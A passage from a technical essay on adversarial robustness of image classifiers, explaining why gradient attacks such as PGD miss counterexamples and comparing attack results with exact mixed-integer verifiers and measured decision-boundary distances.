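The first two conditions put the boundary close enough to reach, and the third keeps the gradient pointing towards it. Results on concentration of measure do not provide anything like the third condition. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* notes that these results explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why attacks find them so easily.

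### The same boundary with different gradients

Both d* and depth depend only on which inputs the classifier gets wrong, while the gradient depends on its scores. Very different scores can produce the same classifications, so neither d* nor depth alone determines whether a gradient attack works.

A construction that Leino gives for another purpose makes this exact. It keeps all of a classifier's predictions but replaces the predicted class's score with the distance to the decision boundary and sets every other score to zero. Under ℓ2, the gradient of this distance has length 1 almost everywhere and points directly away from the nearest boundary point. An attack that starts at the clean input and follows this gradient downhill therefore reaches a counterexample after travelling exactly d*, without leaving the ball. This works for every boundary, even when the ball contains only a tiny pocket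 of counterexamples.

If we instead replace the score of the predicted class with 1, the predictions stay the same, but the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack never moves. Both versions have the same counterexamples at the same depths, yet a gradient attack always succeeds on one and essentially never on the other. Ordinary training produces neither extreme, so shallowness might still go together with bad gradients in practice. Geometry alone can't establish this, because it would be a result of training.

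### A dip beside a competing minimum

A one-dimensional example shows how a gradient can lead away from a counterexample. The feature t runs from 0 to 1, with the clean input at 0.5 and ε = 0.5. The margin is 0.2 + 0.3t, except in a narrow V-shaped dip from t = 0.89 to t = 0.91 that reaches −0.01 at t = 0.9.

The margin is below zero only at the tip of the V. It drops by 0.477 over the first 0.01, so the wrong answers begin about 0.0002 before the lowest point and end about 0.0002 after it, covering 0.04% of the interval. No counterexample is deeper than 0.00021, although the slack is about 0.10.

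From any start below 0.89, an attack that lowers the margin moves left, away from the dip, and stops at the competing minimum at t = 0, where the margin is 0.2. From a start above 0.91, the attack also moves left, but it enters the dip and descends to the bottom. If the steps are short enough, the attack succeeds from every start above 0.89, which is 11% of the interval.

A step is short enough if it is shorter than the stretch of wrong answers, which is about 0.0004 wide. PGD moves a fixed distance at each step, so longer steps can skip over the stretch. With steps of 0.05, a run that starts at 0.93 jumps over the dip, lands at 0.88 and continues to zero. Only about 0.1% of starting points lead to a wrong answer.

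The table below varies the dip's depth and surroundings separately. In the second row, the dip reaches −0.4 instead of −0.01. In the third, it reaches −0.01 again, but the margin to its left slopes the other way, falling from 0.74 at t = 0 to 0.473 at t = 0.89. The last three columns give the share of starts from which PGD succeeds.

| Margin | Greatest depth | Steps below 0.0004 | Steps of 0.001 | Steps of 0.05 |
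|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dip | 0.00021 | 11% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Deeper dip | 0.0046 | 11% | 11% | 2.3% |
| Original dip, slope reversed on the left | 0.00021 | 100% | 41% | 0.8% |

With very short steps, making the counterexample 22 times as deep changes nothing, while reversing the slope makes the attack succeed from every starting point. With steps of 0.05, the extra depth helps more than reversing the slope. So Zhou and colleagues' explanation is partly right. A shallow violation can be hard to find because the attack steps over it, but an attack whose steps are shorter than the violating region can't miss it this way.

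Attacks that use the gradient's full value instead of its sign can also overshoot. Near a minimum with curvature λ, gradient descent with step size η multiplies its distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ at each step. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) explains that the iterates move away from the minimum once ηλ exceeds 2. If the dip is a parabola of the same height and width, its curvature is about 2 × 0.48/0.01², or 9,600, so η must be below 0.00021 for descent to settle in it. With η that small, each step outside the dip, where the slope is 0.3, covers only about 0.00006. A run from t = 1 would need over 1,400 steps to reach the dip.

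*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) shows that when every minimum is unstable in this way, descent converges to one only from a set of starting points with measure zero. These papers are about training, where descent changes a network's weights, but the formula is the same when an attack changes the input. Escaping sharp minima is often welcome in training, and *Flatland* (2026) lists it among the proven benefits of large steps. For an attack, though, the sharp minimum may be the counterexample. The attack can still succeed without converging there, because it needs to land on a wrong answer only once.

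Convergence proofs for PGD don't rule out competing minima either. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that on a sufficiently wide network, and for a small enough radius and step size, PGD ends near a local minimum of its objective, which may not be the lowest one. In the dip example, an attack that stops at t = 0 is consistent with such a theorem.

A gradient attack can succeed even when the margin has many local minima. The tightly clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues reported came from many local maxima of the loss, spread widely through the ball. If all of them are counterexamples, the attack succeeds whichever one it reaches. It fails only when it stops at a minimum with a positive margin while a violation exists elsewhere in the ball.

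### What restarts can show

PGD's random starts are meant to keep it from getting stranded in local minima, as *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) notes. If one run succeeds with probability p, then R independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^R. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^R.

For the original dip, shortening the steps helps far more than adding restarts. With very short steps, p is 0.11 and 20 restarts succeed about 90% of the time. With steps of 0.05, p is about 0.001, so 20 restarts succeed only 2% of the time and 1,000 restarts succeed only 65% of the time.

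The formula also gives an upper limit on p when every run fails. If p were 0.3%, a thousand runs would all fail with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a thousand failures put p below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. In general, the limit after R failed runs is about 3/R. Mądry and colleagues found no outliers in 100,000 starts on a single image, which gives a limit of about 0.003%.

These limits apply to the basin of attraction for one attack with one set of parameters. They do not determine how many wrong answers the ball contains or how deep those are. A basin covering 0.003% of a one-dimensional interval is small, but one covering the same fraction of a 25-dimensional ball would be far larger than the regions calculated above.

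Probably no practical number of restarts is enough for every network. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. If PGD with a modest number of steps and restarts found a counterexample whenever one existed, it would be a fast randomised solution to an NP-complete problem, which most computer scientists think is impossible. If they are right, some networks must contain counterexamples that PGD misses. This is a worst-case argument, so it doesn't show that such networks arise from ordinary training or that the missed counterexamples are shallow.

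### Thin caps and isolated pockets

A thin cap forms where a larger region of wrong answers just reaches into the ball, as in the corner of the loan classifier's square. An isolated pocket is a small region of wrong answers with correct answers on every side. Both can be equally shallow, but a cap is shallow because of the radius the tester chose, so a larger ε makes it deeper. A pocket's depth depends on the network and doesn't change with ε.

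The depth bound applies to both caps and pockets, though it is exact for a linear cap and usually loose for a pocket. The volume formula describes only a cap whose margin is close to linear. If there is also only one rival class, one sign-gradient step from the clean input is guaranteed to reach such a cap. The restart formula applies to both caps and pockets, but p is 1 for a linear cap and can be very small for a pocket.

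Extending the one-dimensional dip to n inputs shows how minute. Let every feature run from 0 to 1, and let the margin rise equally with each feature, so that the attack lowers them all at the same rate. Put the pocket in a cube 0.02 wide, centred where every feature is 0.9. With very short steps, the attack can enter this cube only if it starts inside it or in the narrow band of points that lead diagonally down to it. Even if every run that enters the cube succeeds, the successful starts make up at most

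0.02ⁿ + n × 0.09 × 0.02ⁿ⁻¹

of the ball. For one input this is the 11% found above. For two it is 0.4%, and for 25 it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹.

This happens to be close to the share of the ball that the thin cap occupied in 25 dimensions. PGD finds the cap from every start but would almost never find the pocket. The small volume prevents PGD from succeeding only for the pocket, because the gradient outside the pocket gives no information about it. Single-step attacks are also limited in direction. *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025) notes that FGSM can vary only the length of its step along one gradient direction, whereas a verifier can find failures that lie off it.

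A thin cap isn't always easy to find, because the highest-scoring rival class can differ from one part of the ball to another. For example, let t run from −1 to 1, with the clean input at 0. The margin over class A is 0.9 + 0.8t, the margin over class B is 0.9 − t, and the overall margin is the smaller of the two. If the attack starts left of 0, class A is the closer rival, so the attack moves to t = −1 and stops at a margin of 0.1. If it starts right of 0, it moves to t = 1, where the margin is −0.1 and class B has the highest score. Half of all starts fail, although every score is linear and the wrong answers form a cap. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) makes the same point about linear models with several classes, and proposes attacking each rival class in turn.

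A counterexample's position doesn't show which kind of region it belongs to. Zhou and colleagues shifted every feature of a planted point by at least 98% of ε, which puts the point near a corner of the ball, where a thin cap would also be. If the margin were linear throughout those balls, a single step would have found the planted points in their two-class networks, so the gradients must change somewhere in the ball.

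### Failures that need no nearness

A gradient attack can fail in several ways, and only one of them requires the region of wrong answers to be narrow:

| Cause | Effect on the attack | Must the violation be shallow? |
|---|---|---|
| Competing minimum | It stops where the margin is low but positive | No |
| Steps too long | It jumps over the wrong answers | They must be narrow along its path |
| Too few or too short steps | It runs out of steps on the way | No |
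| Flat gradient | It doesn't move | No |
| Unsuitable loss | It finds the highest loss but not the lowest margin | No |

A gradient can be zero because the scores don't change. If all the ReLU units in a layer are off, for example, small changes to the input have no effect on the scores. Suppose the margin is 0.5 from t = 0 to t = 0.8 and then falls in a straight line to −1 at t = 1. The wrong answers cover more than 13% of the interval and are over 600 times as deep as the original dip, but PGD still fails from 80% of starts because the gradient there is zero.

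The loss can also be flat where the margin isn't. For two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −∇m / (1 + eᵐ),

where m is the margin. At a margin of 20, the loss gradient is about two billionths as large as the margin's gradient. This alone doesn't stop PGD, which uses only the sign. But at a margin somewhere around 100, e⁻ᵐ becomes too small for the single-precision arithmetic that most networks use, and the computed gradient is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so no feature moves.

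This failure is most likely to occur far from the boundary. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that when training continued long past the point of lowest test loss, inputs away from the boundary increasingly had vanishing loss gradients, many of which the computer rounded to zero. Moving the boundary closer to such an input would, if anything, make the input easier to attack.

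With more than two classes, an attack can maximise cross-entropy perfectly and still fail. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …), with one exponential term for the margin over each rival class. In a three-class problem, a point where both margins are 0.1 is classified correctly and has a loss of 1.03. A point where one margin is −0.1 and the other is 2 is misclassified, but its loss is only 0.81. Cross-entropy is higher at the first point because it sums terms for both margins, whereas a single negative margin is enough to cause an error.

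*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) gives a worked linear example with three classes, in which the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy leaves the answer correct, while a search for the lowest margin finds a counterexample. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains more generally that maximising cross-entropy need not produce an error, because cross-entropy is only an upper bound on the classification error. This problem can't arise with two classes, because the loss rises whenever the margin falls.

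With K classes, the cross-entropy loss at any correctly classified point is below log K, because every term after the 1 is smaller than 1. A counterexample with a margin of −log(K − 1) or lower has a loss of at least log K, which is higher than the loss at any correctly classified point. A perfect maximiser of cross-entropy can therefore miss violations only if all of them have margins above −log(K − 1), which is about −2.2 for ten classes. The margin measures a difference in scores, so where the scores change slowly, such a violation can still be far from the boundary.

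## Measured distances to the boundary in image classifiers

Image classifiers have too many input dimensions for anyone to map the whole decision boundary around a photograph, so researchers estimate the distance to the boundary's nearest point, how many other directions reach it at a similar distance, and how sharply it bends. Almost any search will find a misclassified image when there are some close by in many directions, but it may fail when they all lie in a single narrow direction.

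### Distances from attacks

The best-known early method is DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016. It treats the network as linear around the current input, which makes the boundary with each rival class flat and its distance easy to compute. DeepFool then steps straight to the nearest of these flat boundaries. If m is the margin over that rival, the step under the ℓ2 norm is

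−m(x) · ∇m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖².

Real boundaries are curved, so the network may still give the right answer after this step. In that case, DeepFool treats the network as linear around the new point and steps again. It stops at the first wrong answer and uses the length of the total change as its estimate of d*.

On the original loan classifier, DeepFool's first step has length 0.7/5 = 0.14, and the estimate is exact. On the changed version with a pocket, the step has length 1.10/5 = 0.22 and leads to the straight boundary, although the pocket is only about 0.10 from the clean applicant. Like any attack, DeepFool therefore gives an upper bound on d*, and measuring how loose that bound is requires an exact solver.

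Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, also looked for a lower bound. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces a network with the average of its answers over many noisy copies of the input. This makes it possible to compute a radius within which the averaged classifier's answer almost certainly stays the same. But the radius applies to the averaged classifier, not the original network, so the two bounds are not on the same quantity. Nanda and colleagues warn against reading much into comparing the bounds.

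Logistic regression has flat boundaries, so distances to them can be computed exactly. The median distance was 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes. Merging those hundred classes into twenty reduced the median to 0.06, so having fewer classes doesn't guarantee a more distant boundary.

### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured much more of the decision boundary than its nearest point. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs, ten from each class, and two ResNet-50 convolutional networks. One network had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training with perturbations of up to 0.5. Both classify all 100 photographs correctly.

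For each photograph, they searched for the shortest change δ that leads to a wrong answer. An optimiser minimised

1 / L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖,

where L is the cross-entropy loss and κ sets how much the length of the change counts. It also had to keep every pixel within its permitted range. They then repeated the search with the extra condition that the new change be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions for every photograph. Each search takes the best direction still available, so the boundary should get further away from one direction to the next.

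The accuracies they report for each direction give the number of photographs, out of 100, that have a boundary within a given ℓ2 distance:

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 2nd | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 2nd | Adversarial, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 89 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
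| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, nearly half the photographs are within 0.1 of the boundary. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a photograph, moves each value by 0.0018, which is less than half a brightness level. The tenth direction is nearly as useful to an attacker as the first, since it still reaches the boundary within 0.25 for 89 photographs.

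A single flat boundary can't produce this pattern. If the first direction is the shortest path to a flat boundary, any move at right angles to that direction runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. The boundary must either curve around the photograph or consist of several pieces, perhaps bordering different classes.

To see what lies between the 50 directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of them for each photograph and located the boundary along each combination by bisection. They repeated this with smaller sets of directions and found that the average distance grew smoothly as they added directions, mostly over the first few. In some photographs, though, the boundary was much further away between two directions than along either.

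These averages probably understate the distance to the boundary, because Paiton and colleagues left out every random direction in which the boundary lay beyond the permitted pixel range. This removed up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the other. The boundary is probably further away in those directions than in the ones they kept.

They conclude that their results contradict the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points. The evidence is convincing for the nearest errors of an ordinary network on photographs. But their optimiser relies on gradients, so it finds regions that gradients lead to and could miss a small pocket of errors elsewhere around the photograph, just as PGD could.

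They repeated the work on 500 MNIST digits and describe the results as largely consistent, although the distance to the boundary grows much faster with each successive direction. In the ordinary network, the boundary lies within a distance of 2 along the first direction for 98% of the digits, but along the fifth for only about 15%. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits.

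Paiton and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the digits' pixels, most of which are almost fully black or white and so can change in only one direction. Most of the counterexamples they found lie in thin regions between the decision boundary and the edge of the pixel range. These regions resemble the thin caps of the previous section, except that the pixel range, rather than the tester's ε, limits them.

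### How the boundary bends

To measure curvature, we can describe the boundary near one of its points as a graph, with one coordinate given by a function g of all the others. Its bending is then given by the shape operator, the matrix

S = −(I + ∇g∇gᵀ)⁻¹ H / √(1 + ‖∇g‖²),

where H contains the second derivatives of g. The eigenvalues of S are the principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the boundary. A curvature of 10 means that the boundary bends like a circle of radius 0.1, and a curvature of zero means that it is straight in that direction. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so its second derivatives are of no use. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with a smooth activation function, which hardly affected accuracy.

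In their convention, curvature is positive where the boundary curves around the photograph and negative where it bends away. At the point nearest to the photograph, the boundary can't curve around it more tightly than a circle whose radius is the distance to the photograph, because otherwise another part of the boundary would be closer.

The boundary had both positive and negative curvatures at all ten points measured for each of 50 photographs. In the ordinary network, the average curvature was negative, even within the directions that the search had picked out. This suggests that the boundary is close in so many directions because several pieces of it surround the photograph, rather than one piece curving around it. The boundary also bends more at these points than at points between two test photographs. It is much flatter within random sets of directions, so sampling directions at random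 will underestimate how much the boundary bends where attacks cross it.

Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier studies calculated curvature incorrectly, and they test the older formulas on spheres, where every curvature is one divided by the radius. The formula from Poole and colleagues (2016) is better than this test suggests. For a radius of 0.1, every curvature should be 10, and Paiton and colleagues report an average error of 5 in two dimensions, 2 in five and 1 in ten. One extra zero in a list of otherwise correct curvatures would produce exactly these errors. For a photograph, the list has thousands of curvatures, so an extra zero would hardly matter.

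### How much boundary lies nearby

Two photographs can be equally far from the boundary but have very different amounts of boundary near them. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* estimates this amount from the volume of a thin layer around the boundary. If the layer extends a small distance t to each side, its volume is about 2t times the area of the boundary, which follows from a formula Hermann Weyl published in 1939. In the loan example, the boundary crosses the unit square along a line 1.17 long, so the layer within 0.01 of it fills 2.3% of the square.

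The method is to attack random inputs to a network within a very small radius and count how often the predicted class changes. The paper applies it to the whole input space, the area around the training data and the area between the training classes. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with higher accuracy had less boundary. In fully connected networks, this relationship varied with the data set.

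The attack is FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. One step is usually enough over such short distances, particularly on ReLU networks. But the count misses some of the boundary whenever the attack fails, so it gives a lower bound on the volume. A network trained for too long could therefore seem to have less boundary simply because its gradients have vanished at points away from the training data.

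### Differences between images and between classes

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used a complete verifier instead of an attack. They studied 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training, on 100 training digits and 100 test digits, excluding any digit that a network misclassified. The verifier took nearly two hours per digit on average to narrow d* to an interval, usually 0.002 wide under ℓ∞, although the largest network has only about 3,000 hidden units.

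On the training digits, the mean radius that the verifier could prove safe ranged from 0.030 to 0.073, depending on the network. The radius varied even more between digits within a network. In the network with the highest mean, one digit had a safe radius of only 0.005.

Because of this spread, the choice of ε can change which network looks more robust. At ε = 0.012, one network had no counterexamples for any of the training digits, while another had none for 93% of them. At ε = 0.04, the first network had none for 49% of the digits, and the second had none for 66%.

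Bosman and colleagues report that the distances in 11 of the 12 networks fit a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance follows a bell curve. In such a distribution, most digits lie fairly close to the boundary and a few lie much further away. But this conclusion rests on a statistical test that did not reject the log-normal shape with about 100 digits per network, and did reject it with 400. They attribute the rejection to the test being too strict with large samples, but larger samples also make real departures from a distribution easier to detect, so the log-normal shape is probably only an approximation.

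A digit that is close to the boundary in one network tends to be close in others, though not reliably. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.55 for training digits and 0.39 for test digits. The distances themselves did not differ significantly between training and test digits, so training on a digit doesn't appear to affect its distance from the boundary.

Some classes can also lie closer to the boundary than others. Nanda and colleagues divided five image data sets into 151 groups by class, gender or ethnicity. For each group, they computed the share of images that a network classifies correctly and that lie further than τ from the boundary, and compared these shares over all values of τ. They studied five common convolutional designs, including ResNet-50, mostly with DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

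One of the data sets, UTKFace, contains photographs of faces, and the networks had to predict each person's age group. In all the networks, photographs of people aged 40 to 60 and of Black people were closer to the boundary than others, while those of children under 15 and of Asian people were further away. For the 15 to 25 and over-60 age groups, the result depended on the network. Nanda and colleagues conclude that both the data and the network contribute to these differences. After one pass through the training data, more than 80% of the comparisons already showed a difference in the same direction as in the finished network.

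The two attacks agreed on whether a group was closer to the boundary or further away in 94% of cases. They could agree and still be wrong, because both could overestimate the same distances. For logistic regression, where the exact distances are known, each attack was right about only 125 of the 151 groups. This is surprisingly low, since DeepFool's first step should be exact on a linear classifier. Some of the errors may involve groups whose distances hardly differ from the rest.

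If classes lie at different distances from the decision boundary, a single test radius reaches far past the boundary for some classes and barely past it for others. An attack's overall success rate then combines results from both groups.

### After adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the median distance to the nearest boundary from just over 0.1 to somewhere between 0.5 and 1. A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, gave the same pattern. The type of training affected distance far more than the network's design did. Their abstract says they measure how much distances and curvatures "reduce" after adversarial training, but in their data only the curvatures do.

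The number of directions also changes. Within the training radius of 0.5, 28 of the 100 photographs have a counterexample in the first direction, but only 7 have one in the second. So for about three-quarters of the vulnerable photographs, the search found errors within this radius in only one of its perpendicular directions. A flat boundary would have the same effect, and the curvature measurements show a flatter boundary after adversarial training.

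A flatter boundary isn't necessarily easier to attack, though, because classifiers with the same boundary can have very different gradients on the way to it.

Adversarial training also brings a wider mix of rival classes close to most photographs. Paiton and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when the errors are spread more evenly over the rival classes. Entropy rose for eight of ten classes in ResNet-50 (from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, for example) and for six of ten in the larger network. With more rivals nearby, a gradient attack has more chances to move toward the wrong one.

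Some of the more distant errors are hardly errors. Paiton and colleagues show a photograph of a ship that, after a change of length 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance. Their photograph of a horse, however, still clearly shows a horse after a change of length 1.2. At these distances, it is no longer safe to assume that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball.

### Whether distances cluster at the training radius

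Adversarial training penalises errors within a radius ε, so it should do little to move the boundary once the boundary lies beyond ε. Many values of d* might therefore end up just past the training radius. If a tester then chose a slightly larger radius, that radius would exceed d* by very little on many images.

Bosman and colleagues' results for two MNIST designs allow a check. The third column below gives the range for the mean d* on test digits, from the largest radius that the verifier proved safe to the smallest at which it found a counterexample. The last two columns give the share of correctly classified digits whose classification PGD fails to change.

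| Network | Training radius | Mean d* under ℓ∞ | Survive PGD at 0.2 | Survive PGD at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | none | 0.073–0.076 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Fully connected | 0.2 (FGSM) | 0.223–0.226 | 66% | 16% |
| Fully connected | 0.3 (PGD) | 0.290–0.293 | 87% | 81% |
| Convolutional | none | 0.127–0.143 | 11% | 0% |
| Convolutional | 0.1 (PGD) | 0.133–0.186 | 41% | 0.5% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 (PGD) | 0.288–0.324 | 97% | 94% |

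For the convolutional network with a training radius of 0.3, the values of d* cluster just above that radius, as expected. PGD at 0.3 fails on 94% of the digits, so unless it missed many counterexamples, nearly all of them have a d* above 0.3. Yet the mean d* is at most 0.324, so most values must exceed the training radius by only a few hundredths. The fully connected network with a radius of 0.2 shows similar evidence of clustering, since half of its digits survive PGD at 0.2 but not at 0.3.

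There is no such cluster at a training radius of 0.1, where PGD fails on 41% of the digits at a distance of 0.2. Without adversarial training, the same design had a mean d* of at least 0.127, so many digits were probably already more than 0.1 from the boundary, leaving little for the training to correct.

Photographs also show no sign of clustering near the training radius. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues measured, 16 photographs lie between 0.25 and 0.5 from the boundary, and 32 lie between 0.5 and 1. The second interval is twice as wide, so photographs are equally common per unit of distance on both sides of the training radius of 0.5. Bosman and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Among the photographs this network classifies correctly, PGD changes the answer for about 20% within 4/255 and for another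 20% between 4/255 and 8/255, and it fails on the remaining 59%. These intervals are too coarse to rule out a narrow cluster, and all the distances come from attacks.

Exact distances are much harder to obtain for photographs. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network that Bosman and colleagues trained with PGD, the verifier could not settle any radius for 62% of the test photographs. Even so, how well training removed errors plausibly explains the difference between digits and photographs. On the digits, training at 0.3 removed the errors that PGD can find from nearly the whole ball, so the boundary stopped just outside it. For the photographs, 28% still had an error inside the ball in one network and about 41% in the other, so the boundary never reached the ball's edge.

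For the clustered digits, a test radius of 0.32 or 0.33 would leave a slack of perhaps 0.01 to 0.03, and no counterexample within that radius could be deeper than that slack. The distances alone can't show whether these shallow regions are caps that PGD reaches from any starting point or pockets that it misses.

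## Gradient attacks compared with exact solvers

When an attack fails on an image, an exact solver (a complete verifier) can determine whether an adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbation ball. Running both on the same images shows how many vulnerable images the attack missed. If the solver also computes d*, it shows how far the ball extended past the decision boundary for each missed image.

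### From a ReLU network to a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program looks for the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Most of a ReLU network already has this form, because each layer computes weighted sums. The exception is the ReLU itself, y = max(z, 0). Tjeng and colleagues encode it with an extra variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. They first compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the unit's input z over the whole ball. If l is negative and u is positive, the constraints are

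y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

A tiny example network takes the loan applicant's two features and has one hidden unit with input z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.6. Its margin is 0.3 − y. At the clean applicant (0.50, 0.50), z is −0.1, so the unit is off and the margin is 0.3. Within the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.15, z ranges from −0.55 at (0.35, 0.65) to 0.35 at (0.65, 0.35). The last two constraints become y ≤ 0.35a and y ≤ z + 0.55(1 − a).

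If a is 0, the constraint y ≤ 0.35a forces y to be 0, and y ≥ z then requires z to be zero or below. If a is 1, the constraints force y to equal z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z to be zero or above. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, and the problem is linear once a is fixed. The margin is 0.3 everywhere when a = 0, but when a = 1 it is 0.3 − z, which falls to −0.05 at (0.65, 0.35), and the solver returns that corner as a counterexample. To find d*, the solver treats the radius as a variable and finds the smallest value that allows a wrong answer. That value is 0.133, which leaves a slack of 0.017.

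PGD finds the same corner from only a third of its starting points. In the rest of the square, the unit is off, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The solver avoids this problem because it accounts for both values of a.

N hidden units can be on or off in up to 2ᴺ combinations, and because verification is NP-complete, probably no method avoids this exponential growth in every case. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that finding ℓ∞ counterexamples is also NP-hard. They turn any logical formula of a standard type into a classifier that has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula.

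Solvers are usable in practice because most units can't switch on or off within a small ball. If u is zero or below, the unit is off throughout the ball, and if l is zero or above, it is on throughout, so neither case needs the variable a. In one digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested, an average of 121 out of 4,804 units might switch within a radius of 0.1. To save time, Tjeng and colleagues start with quick, loose bounds and compute tighter ones only for units that might still switch.

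The solver also gets quick answers by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem linear but allows some outputs that the network can't produce. For the clean loan applicant, it allows any y up to 0.175, although the true value is 0. If this looser problem contains no wrong answer, that proves no counterexample exists. On the 4,804-unit classifier, the solver settled more than 95% of the digits without fixing any unit as on or off.

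### How many vulnerable digits PGD misses

That classifier, called LPd-CNN_A, has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units. Its training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, whereas adversarial training uses the loss at points that an attack finds. Each training radius has its own copy of the network, and Tjeng and colleagues tested each copy at its own radius on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. For every digit, the solver determined whether an adversarial example existed within that radius.

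The adversarial error is the share of digits that a network misclassifies somewhere in the ball, including those it misclassifies without any perturbation. Subtracting the latter share, the clean error, leaves the vulnerable digits, which the network misclassifies only after a perturbation. The share of vulnerable digits that PGD misses is the exact error minus the PGD error, divided by the exact error minus the clean error.

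| ε | Clean error | Error found by PGD | Exact adversarial error | Vulnerable digits missed | Units that might switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% | 121 |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% | 116 |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% | 151 |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% | 173 |

At a radius of 0.1, PGD missed 27 of 249 vulnerable digits, and at 0.4 it missed 976 of 2,285. The solver found a counterexample for every digit where PGD found one.

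Other networks gave similar results. PGD missed 12% of the vulnerable digits in an adversarially trained, fully connected network at a radius of 0.1. In a larger convolutional network with the same kind of training as LPd-CNN_A, it missed at least 7% at 0.1 and 34% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 photographs it missed at least 15% in one network and 18% in another.

These last figures are minimums because the solver stopped after 20 minutes per image and left some images undecided. The uncertainty is greatest for an adversarially trained convolutional network, where the solver left 3% of all digits undecided, so PGD could have missed from 3% to 50% of the vulnerable digits. A complete method that runs out of time can find fewer errors than an attack. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced their commercial solver with a free one, GLPK, it found errors for only 3.50% of the digits at a radius of 0.1, compared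 with 4.11% for PGD.

The rise from 11% to 43% doesn't show the effect of increasing the radius for a single network, because every row in the table is a different network. The number of units that might switch also rises, though not steadily. Each of these units can bend the margin and so change the gradient. But the larger convolutional network had 312 such units at a radius of 0.1, more than any network in the table, and PGD missed only about 7% of its vulnerable digits. The number of these units is therefore a poor guide to whether PGD will miss counterexamples.

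PGD may have been weak in these tests. Tjeng and colleagues do not give its number of steps, and their analysis of the misses uses one random start per digit. On Mądry and colleagues' network, a single run missed 29% of the errors that twenty runs found, a larger share than PGD missed in the first three rows of the table. The networks differ, but restarts alone might have found many of the errors that PGD missed.

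### Misses near the edge of the ball

To see which counterexamples PGD missed, Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable digits of the same four networks by their exact d*, in groups 0.01 wide, and computed the share of each group on which PGD succeeded from its single start. PGD's success rate was very high when d* was small and fell sharply in all four networks as d* approached ε.

This is good evidence that PGD fails more often when the slack is small. The solver computed d* both for the digits PGD broke and for those it missed, so PGD's failures didn't distort the measurement.

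The differences between networks are harder to explain by slack. At the same d*, PGD did worse on the networks trained and tested at larger radii, provided that d* was well below the smaller radius. For example, a digit whose d* is 0.02 in both the 0.1 network and the 0.4 network has a slack of 0.08 in the first and 0.38 in the second. If slack alone determined success, PGD should do better on such digits in the second network, but it did worse.

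The larger ball may contain more places where the attack can get stuck, or training for a larger radius may have changed the gradients. The training radius and the test radius rose together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Testing all four networks at the same radius would help.

With only one start per digit, a falling success rate is also ambiguous. If PGD succeeds on half of the digits in a group, it might succeed on each digit from half of that digit's starting points, in which case ten independent starts per digit would break 99.9% of the digits. Or it might succeed on half of the digits from every start and on the rest from none, in which case restarts would not help. Tjeng and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the success rate for each digit would take many starts.

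They did see that someone could exploit the pattern by training a network to have as many counterexamples as possible with d* just below ε. Such a network would look robust when tested with PGD but still be vulnerable.

### A pool of seven attacks

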